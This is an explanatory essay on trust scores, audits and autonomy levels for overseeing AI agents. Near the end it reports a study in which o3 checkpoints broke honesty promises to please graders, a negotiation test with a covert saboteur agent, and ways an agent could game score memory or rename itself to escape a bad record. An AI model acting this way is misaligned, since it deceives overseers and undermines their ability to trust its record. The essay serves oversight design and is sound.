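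For a single decision with these costs, only the mean of the Beta distribution matters. The loss expected at a given p, (1 − p)L, is linear in p, so its average over the distribution is (1 − mean) × L. Beta(24, 1) and Beta(960, 40) both have a mean of 0.96 and therefore an expected loss of $2, although the first represents 23 results and the second 998. Over 100 unreviewed tasks, the expected loss is $200 in both cases, but the actual loss is harder to predict with the shorter record. This matters to an operator who couldn't survive a run of large losses.

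Reviewers also miss failures. If they catch only a fraction d of them, a review prevents an expected loss of d(1−p)L, and the threshold becomes 1 − c/(dL). With d = 0.5, it falls to 0.92. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and at that rate the threshold would be 0.71. The threshold drops because the review catches less, not because the agent is safer, so the operator should improve the review before using the lower threshold to justify more autonomy.

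The rule also assumes that one failure doesn't lead to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) drops this assumption. Let s be the share of actions that nobody reviews, h the expected harm from one of them, and ρ the extent to which unreviewed errors spread. The average cost per action is then

c(1−s) + hs(1+ρs)

If ρ = 0, reviewing either everything or nothing is cheapest. If errors spread and h is less than c, the best share to leave unreviewed is (c−h)/(2ρh), or everything if that exceeds 1. The following examples use ρ = 1.5, which is an illustrative value, not a measured one. An agent that succeeds 98.8% of the time has h = $0.60, and the operator should leave 78% of its actions unreviewed. An agent that succeeds 96.8% of the time also meets the 0.96 threshold, but the operator should leave only 8% of its actions unreviewed.

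### What one more review is worth

Uncertainty starts to matter when a review also helps the operator make later decisions. Suppose an agent has succeeded at its first 24 tasks, moving it from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(25, 1). Its score is 0.962, and the expected loss from skipping the next review is $1.92. The review costs 8 cents more than it saves on that task, but its result could change what the operator does next.

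| Result of the review | Probability | New counts | Expected loss per unreviewed task | Cheaper policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 25/26 | Beta(26, 1) | $1.85 | Skip reviews |
| Failure | 1/26 | Beta(25, 2) | $3.70 | Review every task |

If the agent fails, reviewing saves $1.70 on every later task. The chance of a failure is 1/26, so the expected saving is about 6.6 cents per later task. Two later tasks are enough to repay the extra 8 cents, and with 100 the information is worth $6.55. The calculation assumes that the operator makes one more review and then sticks to the better policy, and that unreviewed failures are never discovered.

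Repeating the calculation after each success shows how long to keep reviewing. If 100 tasks remain, the operator should continue until the agent has 40 successes in a row; if 1,000 remain, until it has 46. The cost rule alone would end review after 24. This is one reason to base promotion on a lower bound instead of the mean, since promotion usually ends the supply of evidence.

An agent at Beta(625, 25) has the same score of 0.962. One more failure would leave it just above 0.96, so no single result can change the decision. The information from one review therefore has no value, though several reviews together could be useful.

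Schachter's formula for what he calls the value of information is stakes × (1 − score) × uncertainty. At equal stakes, the result is 25 times as large for Beta(25, 1) as for Beta(625, 25). That is the right direction, because the scores are equal but the first rests on less evidence. The formula is still a heuristic, because it leaves out the cost of the review, the number of later tasks and whether the result could change the decision.

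It can also rank agents badly. An agent at Beta(200, 200) fails half the time, but its uncertainty is only 0.005. With stakes of 1, its product is 0.0025, lower than the 0.0030 for the agent that has never failed. Reviewing the bad agent would reveal little new about it, but skipping its reviews would cost an expected $25 per task. Schachter's design avoids this mistake because it sets separate limits on the score.

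### Four levels of autonomy

There are useful options between reviewing everything an agent does and reviewing nothing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, while considering how risky and reversible each action is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately, instead of letting it grow with the agent's capability.

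Schachter uses four levels.

| Level | Score | Uncertainty | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Execute | at least 0.85 | at most 0.15 | Act immediately and report later |
| Soft-Execute | at least 0.75 | at most 0.25 | Act after 10 to 20 minutes unless the user cancels |
| Draft | all other cases, including new agents | | Prepare work for approval |
| Restricted | below 0.60 | below 0.40 | Observe and report only |

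A new agent qualifies for Soft-Execute after six unedited approvals and for Auto-Execute after twelve. The system can then still hold back an unusually risky action, based on the product of stakes, distrust and uncertainty. With the system's failure weight, Auto-Execute requires a true success rate of 0.919. By the cost rule, that rate is high enough for tasks where a failure costs up to about 12 times as much as a review, or roughly $25 if a review costs $2.

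Schachter found that Soft-Execute relieved users more than full autonomy did. Its timer pauses while the user is unavailable, so an email doesn't go out unseen during a meeting. He says publisher emails never use this level, because missing a notification isn't an acceptable excuse when the stakes are high. However, one of his worked examples assigns a publisher email to it.

The Restricted level has a more serious problem. Two dismissed drafts are enough to restrict a new agent, and Schachter requires an "extended clean record" before it can recover. But a restricted agent can't propose any actions, so it has no obvious way to build that record. Under his idle decay, its uncertainty would pass 0.40 after about 12 days, and it would return to drafting without having done anything. An operator could instead give it stored test tasks.

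When a job has several steps, Schachter sends the whole chain for approval if any one step needs it. This protects against a weak step but doesn't account for small risks adding up. Ten independent steps that each succeed 96% of the time all succeed only 66% of the time. If one failure would spoil the whole job, the operator should compare that 66% with the threshold.

### Promote slowly and demote quickly

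The design AWS published in 2026 focuses more on how an agent moves between tiers. It rates each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions and assigns it to one of four tiers. With up to 40 points, an agent can only read and list. From 41 it can write, with human approval for high-risk actions, and from 71 it can execute and modify. Above 90 it has full access, and people check its work only afterwards. Every agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests.

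To be promoted, an agent must score five points above the new tier's floor and stay above that level for the entire 50-action window. It is demoted when its score falls to the floor of its current tier. An agent therefore needs 96 points to enter the top tier but keeps its place until it falls to 91. This gap, called hysteresis, stops an agent near a boundary from repeatedly switching tiers. AWS also demotes an agent immediately if its safety rating falls below a separate floor or the system detects an attempt to inject malicious instructions.

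The AWS score is a weighted index, not a Beta score. Accuracy makes up 25% of it, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each. An agent with full marks on everything else needs an accuracy rating of only 84 to enter the top tier and 64 to stay there. A score of 96 doesn't mean a 96% chance of success, so an operator can't compare it with a threshold calculated from costs.

The gap between the promotion and demotion thresholds works just as well with a Beta score. If λ = 0.99 and an agent succeeds 96% of the time, its score has a random error of about 0.014. With a single threshold of 0.96, the agent would keep gaining and losing autonomy by chance. The operator could instead demote it below 0.96 and promote it only at 0.98, but some agents that deserve promotion would then wait a long time for it.

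*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies the same decision when every handover between person and agent carries a penalty. In its simulations, a higher penalty led to fewer handovers in both directions, so whoever was in control tended to stay in control. A gap between the promotion and demotion thresholds has the same effect.

They also offer some evidence for demoting quickly. Using logs of coding agents and 9,017 decisions from a benchmark, they compared models with a memory of recent incidents to models without one. The models with memory predicted later incidents better in both datasets. This suggests that one failure makes another more likely soon afterwards, a pattern that plain counts don't capture. The evidence is limited, since the analysis was exploratory and the test set for the coding logs contained only 52 incidents with provisional labels.

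In SAFEFLOW, Li and colleagues withdraw an agent's access after a single violation, but only at the sensitivity level the agent mishandled and above. An agent needs a longer record to move up two levels than one, for example 150 or 200 operations instead of 100. Anthropic uses a simpler rule in Claude Code. If its automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

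Demoting an agent immediately makes sense after a violation or severe failure, but not after every mistake. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time still fails once in 50 tasks on average, and demoting it each time would keep it under almost constant review.

### How autonomy hides failures

Once an agent acts alone, the operator stops seeing most of its mistakes. Suppose the system records every unreviewed action as a success unless someone complains, and only a tenth of failures lead to a complaint. If the agent's true success rate falls from 95% when people reviewed everything to 80% when it acts alone, only 2% of its actions are recorded as failures, and its score rises from 0.95 and settles at 0.98.

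If the system records only complaints, the failure count grows while the success count stays the same, so even an excellent agent's score eventually falls towards zero. If it records nothing, the score stays where it was on the day of promotion, or fades.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail judges, who learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they release that defendant. *Apple Tasting* (2023) studies a version in which a learner sees the right answer after only one of its two possible choices, just as you have to bite into an apple to find out whether it is good. Similarly, reviewing an AI agent's work shows whether it is good, and promoting the agent means reviewing its work less often.

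Restricting an agent can hide its successes in the same way. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a gate that may never correct a prediction that was too low, because nobody finds out how the blocked actions would have turned out.

### Check a random sample

The operator can fix this by auditing a random sample of the agent's unreviewed work and counting only the audited results. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the operator audits 5% of 1,000 actions, the operator can expect to find 40 successes and 10 failures. Starting from Beta(1, 1), those counts give a score of 0.79 instead of 0.98.

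The chance of an audit must not depend on how the task turned out. An operator should act on a complaint, but should add the failure to β only if the task was in the random sample. If the operator draws the sample after the agent has acted, the selection can't affect the agent's work.

Many operators will also want to check suspicious actions more often. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that if scores determine which cases people audit, a simple average of the audited cases can stay wrong no matter how many they audit. Weighting each audited result by 1 divided by its probability of being audited corrects this.

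Suppose an automatic check flags 100 of 1,000 actions, and half of those are failures. The other 900 succeed 98% of the time. The operator audits every flagged action and a random 5% of the rest, which makes 145 audits. On average, 94 of the audited actions are successes, a rate of 65%. But each of the 45 randomly chosen actions represents 20 unflagged ones, and counting it 20 times gives the true rate of 932 successes in 1,000.

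The operator should not add these weights directly to α and β, because the distribution would then look as certain as if someone had checked all 1,000 actions. A common approximation of the effective number of results divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights, which gives about 55 here. The operator would add 51.3 to α and 3.7 to β. Keeping flagged and unflagged actions in separate categories is simpler.

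*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses random audits to decide which actions need review. The system sends every action with a confidence score below a threshold to an expert and spot-checks the rest at a fixed rate. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the aim is to let 10% of errors escape, with a spot-check rate of 5% and a step size of 0.01, an error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 0.17 and one found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001.

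Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape approaches the target even if the agent changes over time or the confidence scores are poor. But the guarantee depends on the number of errors, so it takes hold slowly for reliable agents. With the settings above, the guarantee requires 12,000 errors to keep the share within one percentage point of the target, and an agent that fails 2% of the time would have to do 600,000 tasks to make that many. The method also controls only the share of errors that escape, not the total number of errors. If an agent fails at half its tasks and 10% of its errors escape, 5% of all its work still goes out wrong.

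Gibbs and colleagues assume that the auditor always finds the error, but random sampling can't make up for careless audits. If auditors caught failures at the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's study, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would score 0.97, almost the same as if the score relied on complaints. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known failures among the items people review and measuring how many they catch. It also suggests limiting each reviewer's workload and having the system slow down or pause less important agents when reviewers reach the limit.

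AWS also plants test cases, but uses them to check the agent rather than the reviewer. It mixes made-up tasks with known correct behaviour into a small share of traffic, then checks whether the agent used the expected tools in the expected order. It keeps the results out of its production metrics. Keeping them out of a Beta score makes sense too, because the mix of planted tasks differs from the mix of real work.

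### How the audit rate stretches memory

If only audited results count, evidence arrives more slowly, so the score takes longer to respond. If the score has a memory length of M results and the agent does r tasks a day, of which a fraction g are audited, the score's memory lasts M/(rg) days. The table shows the case of an agent that sorts 50 tickets a day and whose success rate falls from 0.98 to 0.80, with λ = 0.99.

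| Share audited | Memory length in days | Days until the score falls below 0.90 | Failures that audits miss in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 20% | 10 | 6 | 47 |
| 5% | 40 | 24 | 224 |
| 1% | 200 | 118 | 1,168 |

Fading evidence by elapsed time keeps the length of the score's memory fixed in days, but leaves less evidence in it. With a 30-day half-life and a 5% audit rate, the score can hold only about 108 ticket results.

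The costs from earlier give a rough way to choose the rate. Each audit costs $2, so auditing a share g of 50 tasks costs $100g a day. After the drop to 0.80, an unreviewed task has an expected loss of $10, which is $8 more than a review. The score needs 59 audited results to reveal the drop, and the agent completes 59/g tasks in that time, so the delay costs $472/g. If such a drop happens once a year, that averages $1.29/g a day. The total is lowest when

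g = √(1.29/100) ≈ 0.11

so the operator should audit about one ticket in nine. At two emails a week, the same calculation gives a rate above 1, which means checking every email. A quiet category produces so little evidence that sampling it saves almost nothing.

An operator can raise the audit rate for a few weeks after a model update, then lower it. The operator must still set each task's chance of an audit before anyone knows the task's result. If the operator combines results from periods with different audit rates into one average, they need different weights.

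### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people grant autonomy when no score does it for them. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

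Anthropic explains this as users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may just have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that require more correction. Most of this work is programming, where people can test the results more easily than in many other fields.

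In a separate sample of requests to Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. If agents fail more often at complex tasks, or their failures there do more harm, then under the cost rule complex tasks would get more human involvement than simple ones. Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, an operator could review every irreversible action by checking less than 1% of all actions.

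Interruptions are useful warnings but unreliable evidence for a trust score. In about a third of them, users supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Counting every interruption as a failure would therefore penalize an agent for finishing the useful part early, and it would be rewarded whenever the user was looking at something else if every uninterrupted turn counted as a success.

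## Test whether the score predicts behaviour

A trust score is meant to be the probability that the next task succeeds. An operator with a log of results can test this by checking how well the score computed from earlier results predicts each later one.

### Replay the log

The replay works as follows:

1. Take the tasks in the order the agent started them, and begin with the starting counts.
2. Before each task, calculate the score using only the results the operator had by then. If results arrive two weeks late, the score can't use them until two weeks later.
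3. Compare the score with what happened and record a penalty.
4. Average the penalties, then repeat the replay with other values of λ. The best λ has the lowest average.

The two usual penalties are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a success is 1 and a failure is 0. If an agent succeeds with probability p and the forecast is q, the average Brier score is

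p(1−p) + (q−p)²

The first part is due to chance, and no forecast can reduce it. The second part is the forecast's error, which is zero only when q equals p. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual result. Its average is also lowest when q equals p.

The log score penalises overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. A failure has a log score of 4.6 after a forecast of 0.99 and 6.9 after a forecast of 0.999, while the Brier score is close to 1 in both cases. After a forecast of exactly 1, a failure has an infinite log score. This would happen if a new Storj node failed its first audit, because Storj's starting counts have β = 0 and so give a forecast of 1.

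The table replays ten results from Beta(1, 1), without fading and with λ = 0.8.

| Result | Forecast, λ = 1 | Brier score | Forecast, λ = 0.8 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Success | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2. Success | 0.67 | 0.111 | 0.67 | 0.111 |
| 3. Success | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.74 | 0.069 |
| 4. Success | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.77 | 0.051 |
| 5. Success | 0.83 | 0.028 | 0.80 | 0.041 |
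| 6. Success | 0.86 | 0.020 | 0.81 | 0.035 |
| 7. Failure | 0.88 | 0.766 | 0.82 | 0.679 |
| 8. Failure | 0.78 | 0.605 | 0.66 | 0.441 |
| 9. Success | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.55 | 0.207 |
| 10. Failure | 0.73 | 0.529 | 0.61 | 0.378 |
| Average | | 0.250 | | 0.226 |

The fading score does slightly worse while the agent keeps succeeding and much better once it starts to fail. It also does better overall on the log score, where lower is better. Multiplying the probabilities that each method gave to the ten results yields 1/1,320 for the plain count and about 1/652 for λ = 0.8, so the total log scores are 7.19 and 6.48.

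The plain count gives the same probability, 1/1,320, to every sequence of seven successes and three failures, because it ignores their order. If the failures had come third, sixth and ninth, λ = 0.8 would have given the sequence a probability of only 1/1,692, and the plain count would have predicted the results better. The replay therefore tests whether the order of the results carries information.

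Ten results are far too few to choose λ, since a twofold difference could easily be luck. Even a long log shows only small differences. For the agent that alternates between success rates of 0.98 and 0.80, λ = 0.99 roughly halves the typical error of a plain count, but the average Brier score falls only from 0.098 to 0.092, because most of that score comes from luck in the individual results. Trying many values of λ on one log also makes the best one look better than it is. It is safer to choose λ on the earlier part of the log and test it on the rest. If several values do about equally well, the choice between them matters little.

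### Judge a failure weight by its cost

A score that gives failures extra weight will do badly in this test. With w = 3, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a score of about 0.75, and the average Brier score is 0.1125, compared with 0.09 for w = 1. Almost any weight above 1 would fail the test, even one that led to good decisions.

The operator should instead replay the decisions on a log of past tasks. For each task, the replay adds $2 if the score would have sent the task to a reviewer, and $50 if the task failed and the score would have let it skip review. This requires knowing how every task turned out, so the log should come from a period when people reviewed everything.

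Suppose an agent succeeds on 97% of tasks and needs a score of 0.96 to act alone. With w = 1, it usually qualifies, and its failures cost an average of $1.50 per task. With w = 2, its score settles at 0.94, so the operator pays $2 per task for reviews. Over 1,000 tasks, the higher weight costs the operator an extra $500.

The weight could make up for that cost by stopping a declining agent sooner. After a fall to 80%, each unreviewed task costs $8 more than a review on average, so the weight would have to stop the agent about 63 tasks earlier to break even. The comparison should include higher thresholds with w = 1, which have the same long-run effect as a weight.

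### Check calibration and runs of failures

A score is calibrated if tasks with a score of about 0.93 succeed about 93% of the time. To check this, the operator groups tasks by score and compares each group's average score with its success rate. If 200 tasks have scores between 0.90 and 0.95, with an average of 0.93, the operator should expect 14 failures, give or take about four. Twenty-eight failures would show that the score is too high in that range. Errors matter most near the threshold for letting the agent act alone, because they change decisions there.

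Calibration alone isn't a sufficient test, because a score that always equals the agent's overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but is the same in the agent's good months and its bad ones.

The operator should also check whether failures cluster. If every order of the results is equally likely, a log of n results with f failures should contain on average

f(f−1)/n

pairs of consecutive failures. With ten failures in 200 results, that is 0.45, and the chance of three or more pairs is below 1%. An operator can run the same check without a formula by shuffling the log a few thousand times and counting how often the shuffled logs have as many pairs as the real one.

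A cluster of failures shows that the results aren't exchangeable, but the operator has to read the failures to find out why. If the agent got worse, a lower λ or a change detector may help. If one wrong exchange rate spoiled several reports, the operator should record them as one result. If each mistake led to the next, which can happen when an agent has memory, it makes sense to return the agent to supervised work after the first mistake.

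### A forgetting factor that adjusts itself

Replaying the log gives a single λ for all of it. Wang and colleagues designed a score that adjusts how much it forgets as results arrive, so nobody has to tune it. It uses the client's old record of a provider to predict the next batch of transactions, and the client keeps more of that record if the prediction is close. They call this "trust in history".

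Suppose the old record has r successes and s failures, and the new batch has a success rate of a. The accuracy of the old record is

1 − √((a − m)² + v)

where m and v are the mean and variance of Beta(r+1, s+1). A record of eight successes and two failures has an accuracy of 0.87 if 80% of the new batch succeeds and 0.53 if only 30% does. The method adds up these accuracies over time, giving more weight to batches and records with more certainty behind them, and the running average becomes the fraction of old evidence to keep. (The printed pseudocode adds the error where the explanation calls for the accuracy, so a programmer should follow the explanation.)

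Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated providers with different patterns of behaviour. The method beat every fixed forgetting factor for a provider that gave good service in 90% of periods and bad service in the rest. For a provider that turned bad halfway through, or whose quality drifted, a fixed factor that discounted old evidence quickly predicted better but kept less evidence. No method could predict the behaviour of a provider that switched between good and bad service every two periods.

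They also replayed 1,034 ratings of five Amazon sellers. The self-adjusting method had an average error of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best fixed factor, 0.82, had an error of 0.35. The fixed factor was chosen after the fact, so matching it without tuning is a respectable result. But 0.34 is more than one star on Amazon's five-star scale, and a difference of 0.01 across five sellers could be chance.

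The error measure is a bigger problem. It averages the absolute difference between forecast and result, which doesn't reward forecasting the true probability. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, always forecasting 0.9 gives an average error of 0.18, while always forecasting certain success gives 0.10. A method can therefore do better in this comparison by being overconfident. An operator who wants to try trust in history should compare it with fixed values of λ using the Brier or log score.

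### A test with negotiating language models

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues tested whether a Beta score can identify an agent secretly working against the others, and whether knowing this helps. Five language-model agents negotiated over projects such as a permit scheme for freight hubs. Each project had five issues with four options each, and a deal needed the votes of four of the five agents. The agents took turns proposing deals for up to 15 rounds. One agent tried to make every negotiation fail while pretending to be an ordinary party with demanding priorities.

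The same five agents played 20 games in a row, and the researchers repeated each series ten times per condition. Every game had at least seven possible deals that met the minimum demands of all four honest agents, who could pass any of them without the saboteur's vote. The agents couldn't see transcripts of earlier games, so only trust scores carried over from one game to the next.

After each game, every agent read the public transcript and counted good and bad conduct by each of the others. Accepting an offer that met its own stated conditions counted in an agent's favour. Demanding an option, rejecting it when offered, and then demanding it again counted against the agent. Rejecting deals or bargaining hard did not alone count as bad conduct. Ordinary code then scaled the counts so that each game added one unit of evidence in total. For example, three good events and one bad one added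 0.75 to α and 0.25 to β. The code started from Beta(1, 1) and faded old evidence with λ = 0.9.

The researchers counted a detection whenever an honest agent gave the saboteur a lower score than it gave any other agent. The main results come from two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, in games with two hard bargainers and two more flexible honest agents. The Beta score detected the saboteur in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. Letting the models choose their own criteria worked better for Gemini (about 98%) but worse for Grok (75% to 89%). A fixed scoring rubric worked well for Grok and poorly for Gemini. The Beta score was never the best method, but only it stayed above 89% in every condition.

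The scores worked better as a ranking than as probabilities. Honest agents ended at about 0.75 to 0.80. The saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to where it started, because the models reported little evidence against it. An operator using a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would sometimes have trusted the saboteur.

The researchers then recalculated the Beta scores from the logged evidence, using different forgetting factors. The averages cover all the models and conditions in this replay.

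| λ | Saboteur detected | Honest agents ranked below the saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 89.8% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 91.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.0 | 89.8% | 2.0% |

Forgetting quickly makes predictions worse, but the other values perform about equally well. This is unsurprising because the saboteur had the same goal in all 20 games, so there was no change for a plain count to miss. The replay also holds the negotiations fixed, although with different scores the agents might have voted differently and produced different evidence.

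Detecting the saboteur did little by itself to help agents reach agreement. When agents saw their trust scores but got no advice on using them, no method significantly raised the agreement rate for either model. With advice, Grok's agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than without trust scores. The effect was clearest in games with one hard bargainer and three flexible agents.

| What Grok received | Games ending in agreement |
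|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Beta scores without advice | 35.5% |
| Beta scores with advice | 68.5% |
| Advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Advice, with random scores | 55.5% |

To test whether the advice worked by improving the scores, the researchers gave advised agents the scores that unadvised agents had formed. Agreement still reached 66%, so nearly all of the gain came from using the scores better. The advice helped Gemini much less, even though Gemini's scores were at least as accurate.

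The logs suggest why. Many negotiations failed because an honest hard bargainer, holding out for more, joined the saboteur in rejecting a good deal. The bargainer usually identified whom to distrust but rarely took into account that the saboteur's rejection made the bargainer's own vote decisive. Gemini disregarded its trust scores in at least 74% of these cases, compared with at most 16% for Grok. An accurate score is therefore little use without a rule for acting on it, such as a threshold for when an agent may work alone.

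### When an agent can profit from its score

A replay assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under a different score. Wang and colleagues assume this too, since the providers in their model don't respond to rewards or penalties. The assumption fails if an agent, or the company that runs it, gains from a good score, because changing λ can then change the behaviour that the score is supposed to predict.

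The sellers of the fake painting on eBay used their good ratings to cheat once, but a more patient cheat can rebuild trust and cheat again. In *TrustGuard*, Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005) simulated a decentralized network of about 1,000 participants, some of which alternated between good and bad conduct. To measure the burden on a cheat, they compared the good conduct it needed to rebuild trust with the bad conduct it got away with while others still trusted it.

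When the cheats switched between good and bad conduct every ten periods, their costs under memories of 5, 10 and 15 periods were in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02. A cheat that knows the memory length can keep its costs low by switching at the same interval. With a memory of ten periods, ten good periods erased even 100 bad ones from the record. Srivatsa and colleagues responded by storing older history in less detail, so that eight numbers covered about 256 periods, and by making trust fall faster than it rises.

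An agent with a bad record may also be able to start again under a new name. If new agents start at Beta(1, 1) and need a score of 0.95 to act alone, the renamed agent qualifies after 18 successes. The most it can lose by misbehaving is therefore the effort of completing 18 tasks. If one fraudulent payment is worth more than that effort, the score won't deter it, however much weight failures carry. This is mainly a problem in open marketplaces, because a company that runs its own agents can control their identities. A marketplace can attach the record to the developer instead of the agent.

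### The price of a lapse

Memory length determines when a lapse has consequences for an agent. Suppose an agent has a nearly perfect score and is trying to keep it at 0.95 or above. The figures in the table leave out the starting counts.

| Memory length | Score lost after one lapse | Lapses in a row it can afford | Successes needed afterwards to return to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 results | 0.05 | 1 | 32 |
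| 1,000 results | 0.001 | 51 | about 1,600 |

With either memory, the agent needs about 31 or 32 successes for each lapse. The short memory lets it recover quickly, while the long memory makes each lapse almost unnoticeable and lets the agent commit 51 at once. An agent that plans to disappear afterwards would much prefer the long memory.

How much a lapse matters to an agent also depends on the agent's patience. With either memory, one lapse lowers the score by about 1 point in total, summed over all later tasks, but the long memory spreads that loss over thousands of tasks. An agent that values each task at 99% of the one before will count 84% of the loss with the short memory and only 9% with the long one. An agent that values each task at 99.99% of the one before will count 91% of the loss even with the long memory.

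*Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* (Aperjis and Johari, 2010) studies how many past sales a site should include when it shows a seller's average rating. It finds that including more sales tends to make patient sellers more truthful but high-quality sellers less truthful. The best number therefore depends on the sellers, and an operator shouldn't assume that a longer record always encourages better conduct.

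Without fading, each new failure lowers the score less as the record grows. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proved that this kind of shrinking penalty eventually destroys certain reputations. In its model, a long-lived player deals with a series of short-lived ones, who see only noisy signals of its conduct. They think it might be a type that always behaves well, but it does whatever benefits it most.

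Such a player can benefit from a good reputation for a long time. But as evidence accumulates, the others' beliefs settle, and a single bad signal barely changes them. The player then loses almost nothing from a small lapse, so it lapses more often, and the lapses eventually reveal its type. The player can keep its reputation permanently only for conduct it would choose even if everyone knew its type.

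The result depends on noisy signals. If the other players could see every action, one lapse could expose the player immediately, and fear of exposure could keep it honest. For an AI agent, this is a reason to prefer reliable checks for a few serious kinds of misconduct over a long record of vague approvals. Cripps and colleagues also suggest that lasting reputations need a continuing source of uncertainty, such as the possibility that the player's type changes. Fading old evidence has a similar effect on a trust score because it stops the record from growing so long that new results no longer matter.

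Short records create a different cycle. Economists have modelled markets in which each new buyer sees only a seller's last few transactions. An opportunistic seller behaves well until its last lapse drops out of view, and then cheats again. Even buyers who know that the seller is opportunistic may trade with it in the meantime, because they expect it to protect its improving record. This rise in trust is called a "reputation bubble", and it comes at the expense of later buyers who don't know the seller's history.

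### Models that try to please their graders

Most office agents don't earn money from a trust score, but training can still teach a model to aim for approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good answers. These versions had received no safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents, which taught some copies that the grader rewards finishing the task above all and others that it rewards honesty.

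They then gave the models coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On average, the models became more likely during training to do what they believed the grader rewarded, though the size of this trend varied between tests.

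A trust score is based largely on graders' verdicts. If an agent works to please its reviewers, even an excellent supervised record may poorly predict what it does when it expects no review. Replaying supervised results can't reveal this, because the agent expected someone to check all of that work.

An operator can check whether an agent does better when it expects review by comparing its reviewed work with random audits it couldn't anticipate. Suppose the agent succeeds at 588 of 600 reviewed tasks (98%) and 186 of 200 audited ones (93%). The gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The audited tasks may have been harder, so the operator should compare tasks of the same kind and apply the same standard to both groups. If the gap remains, only the audited results should count towards letting the agent work alone.
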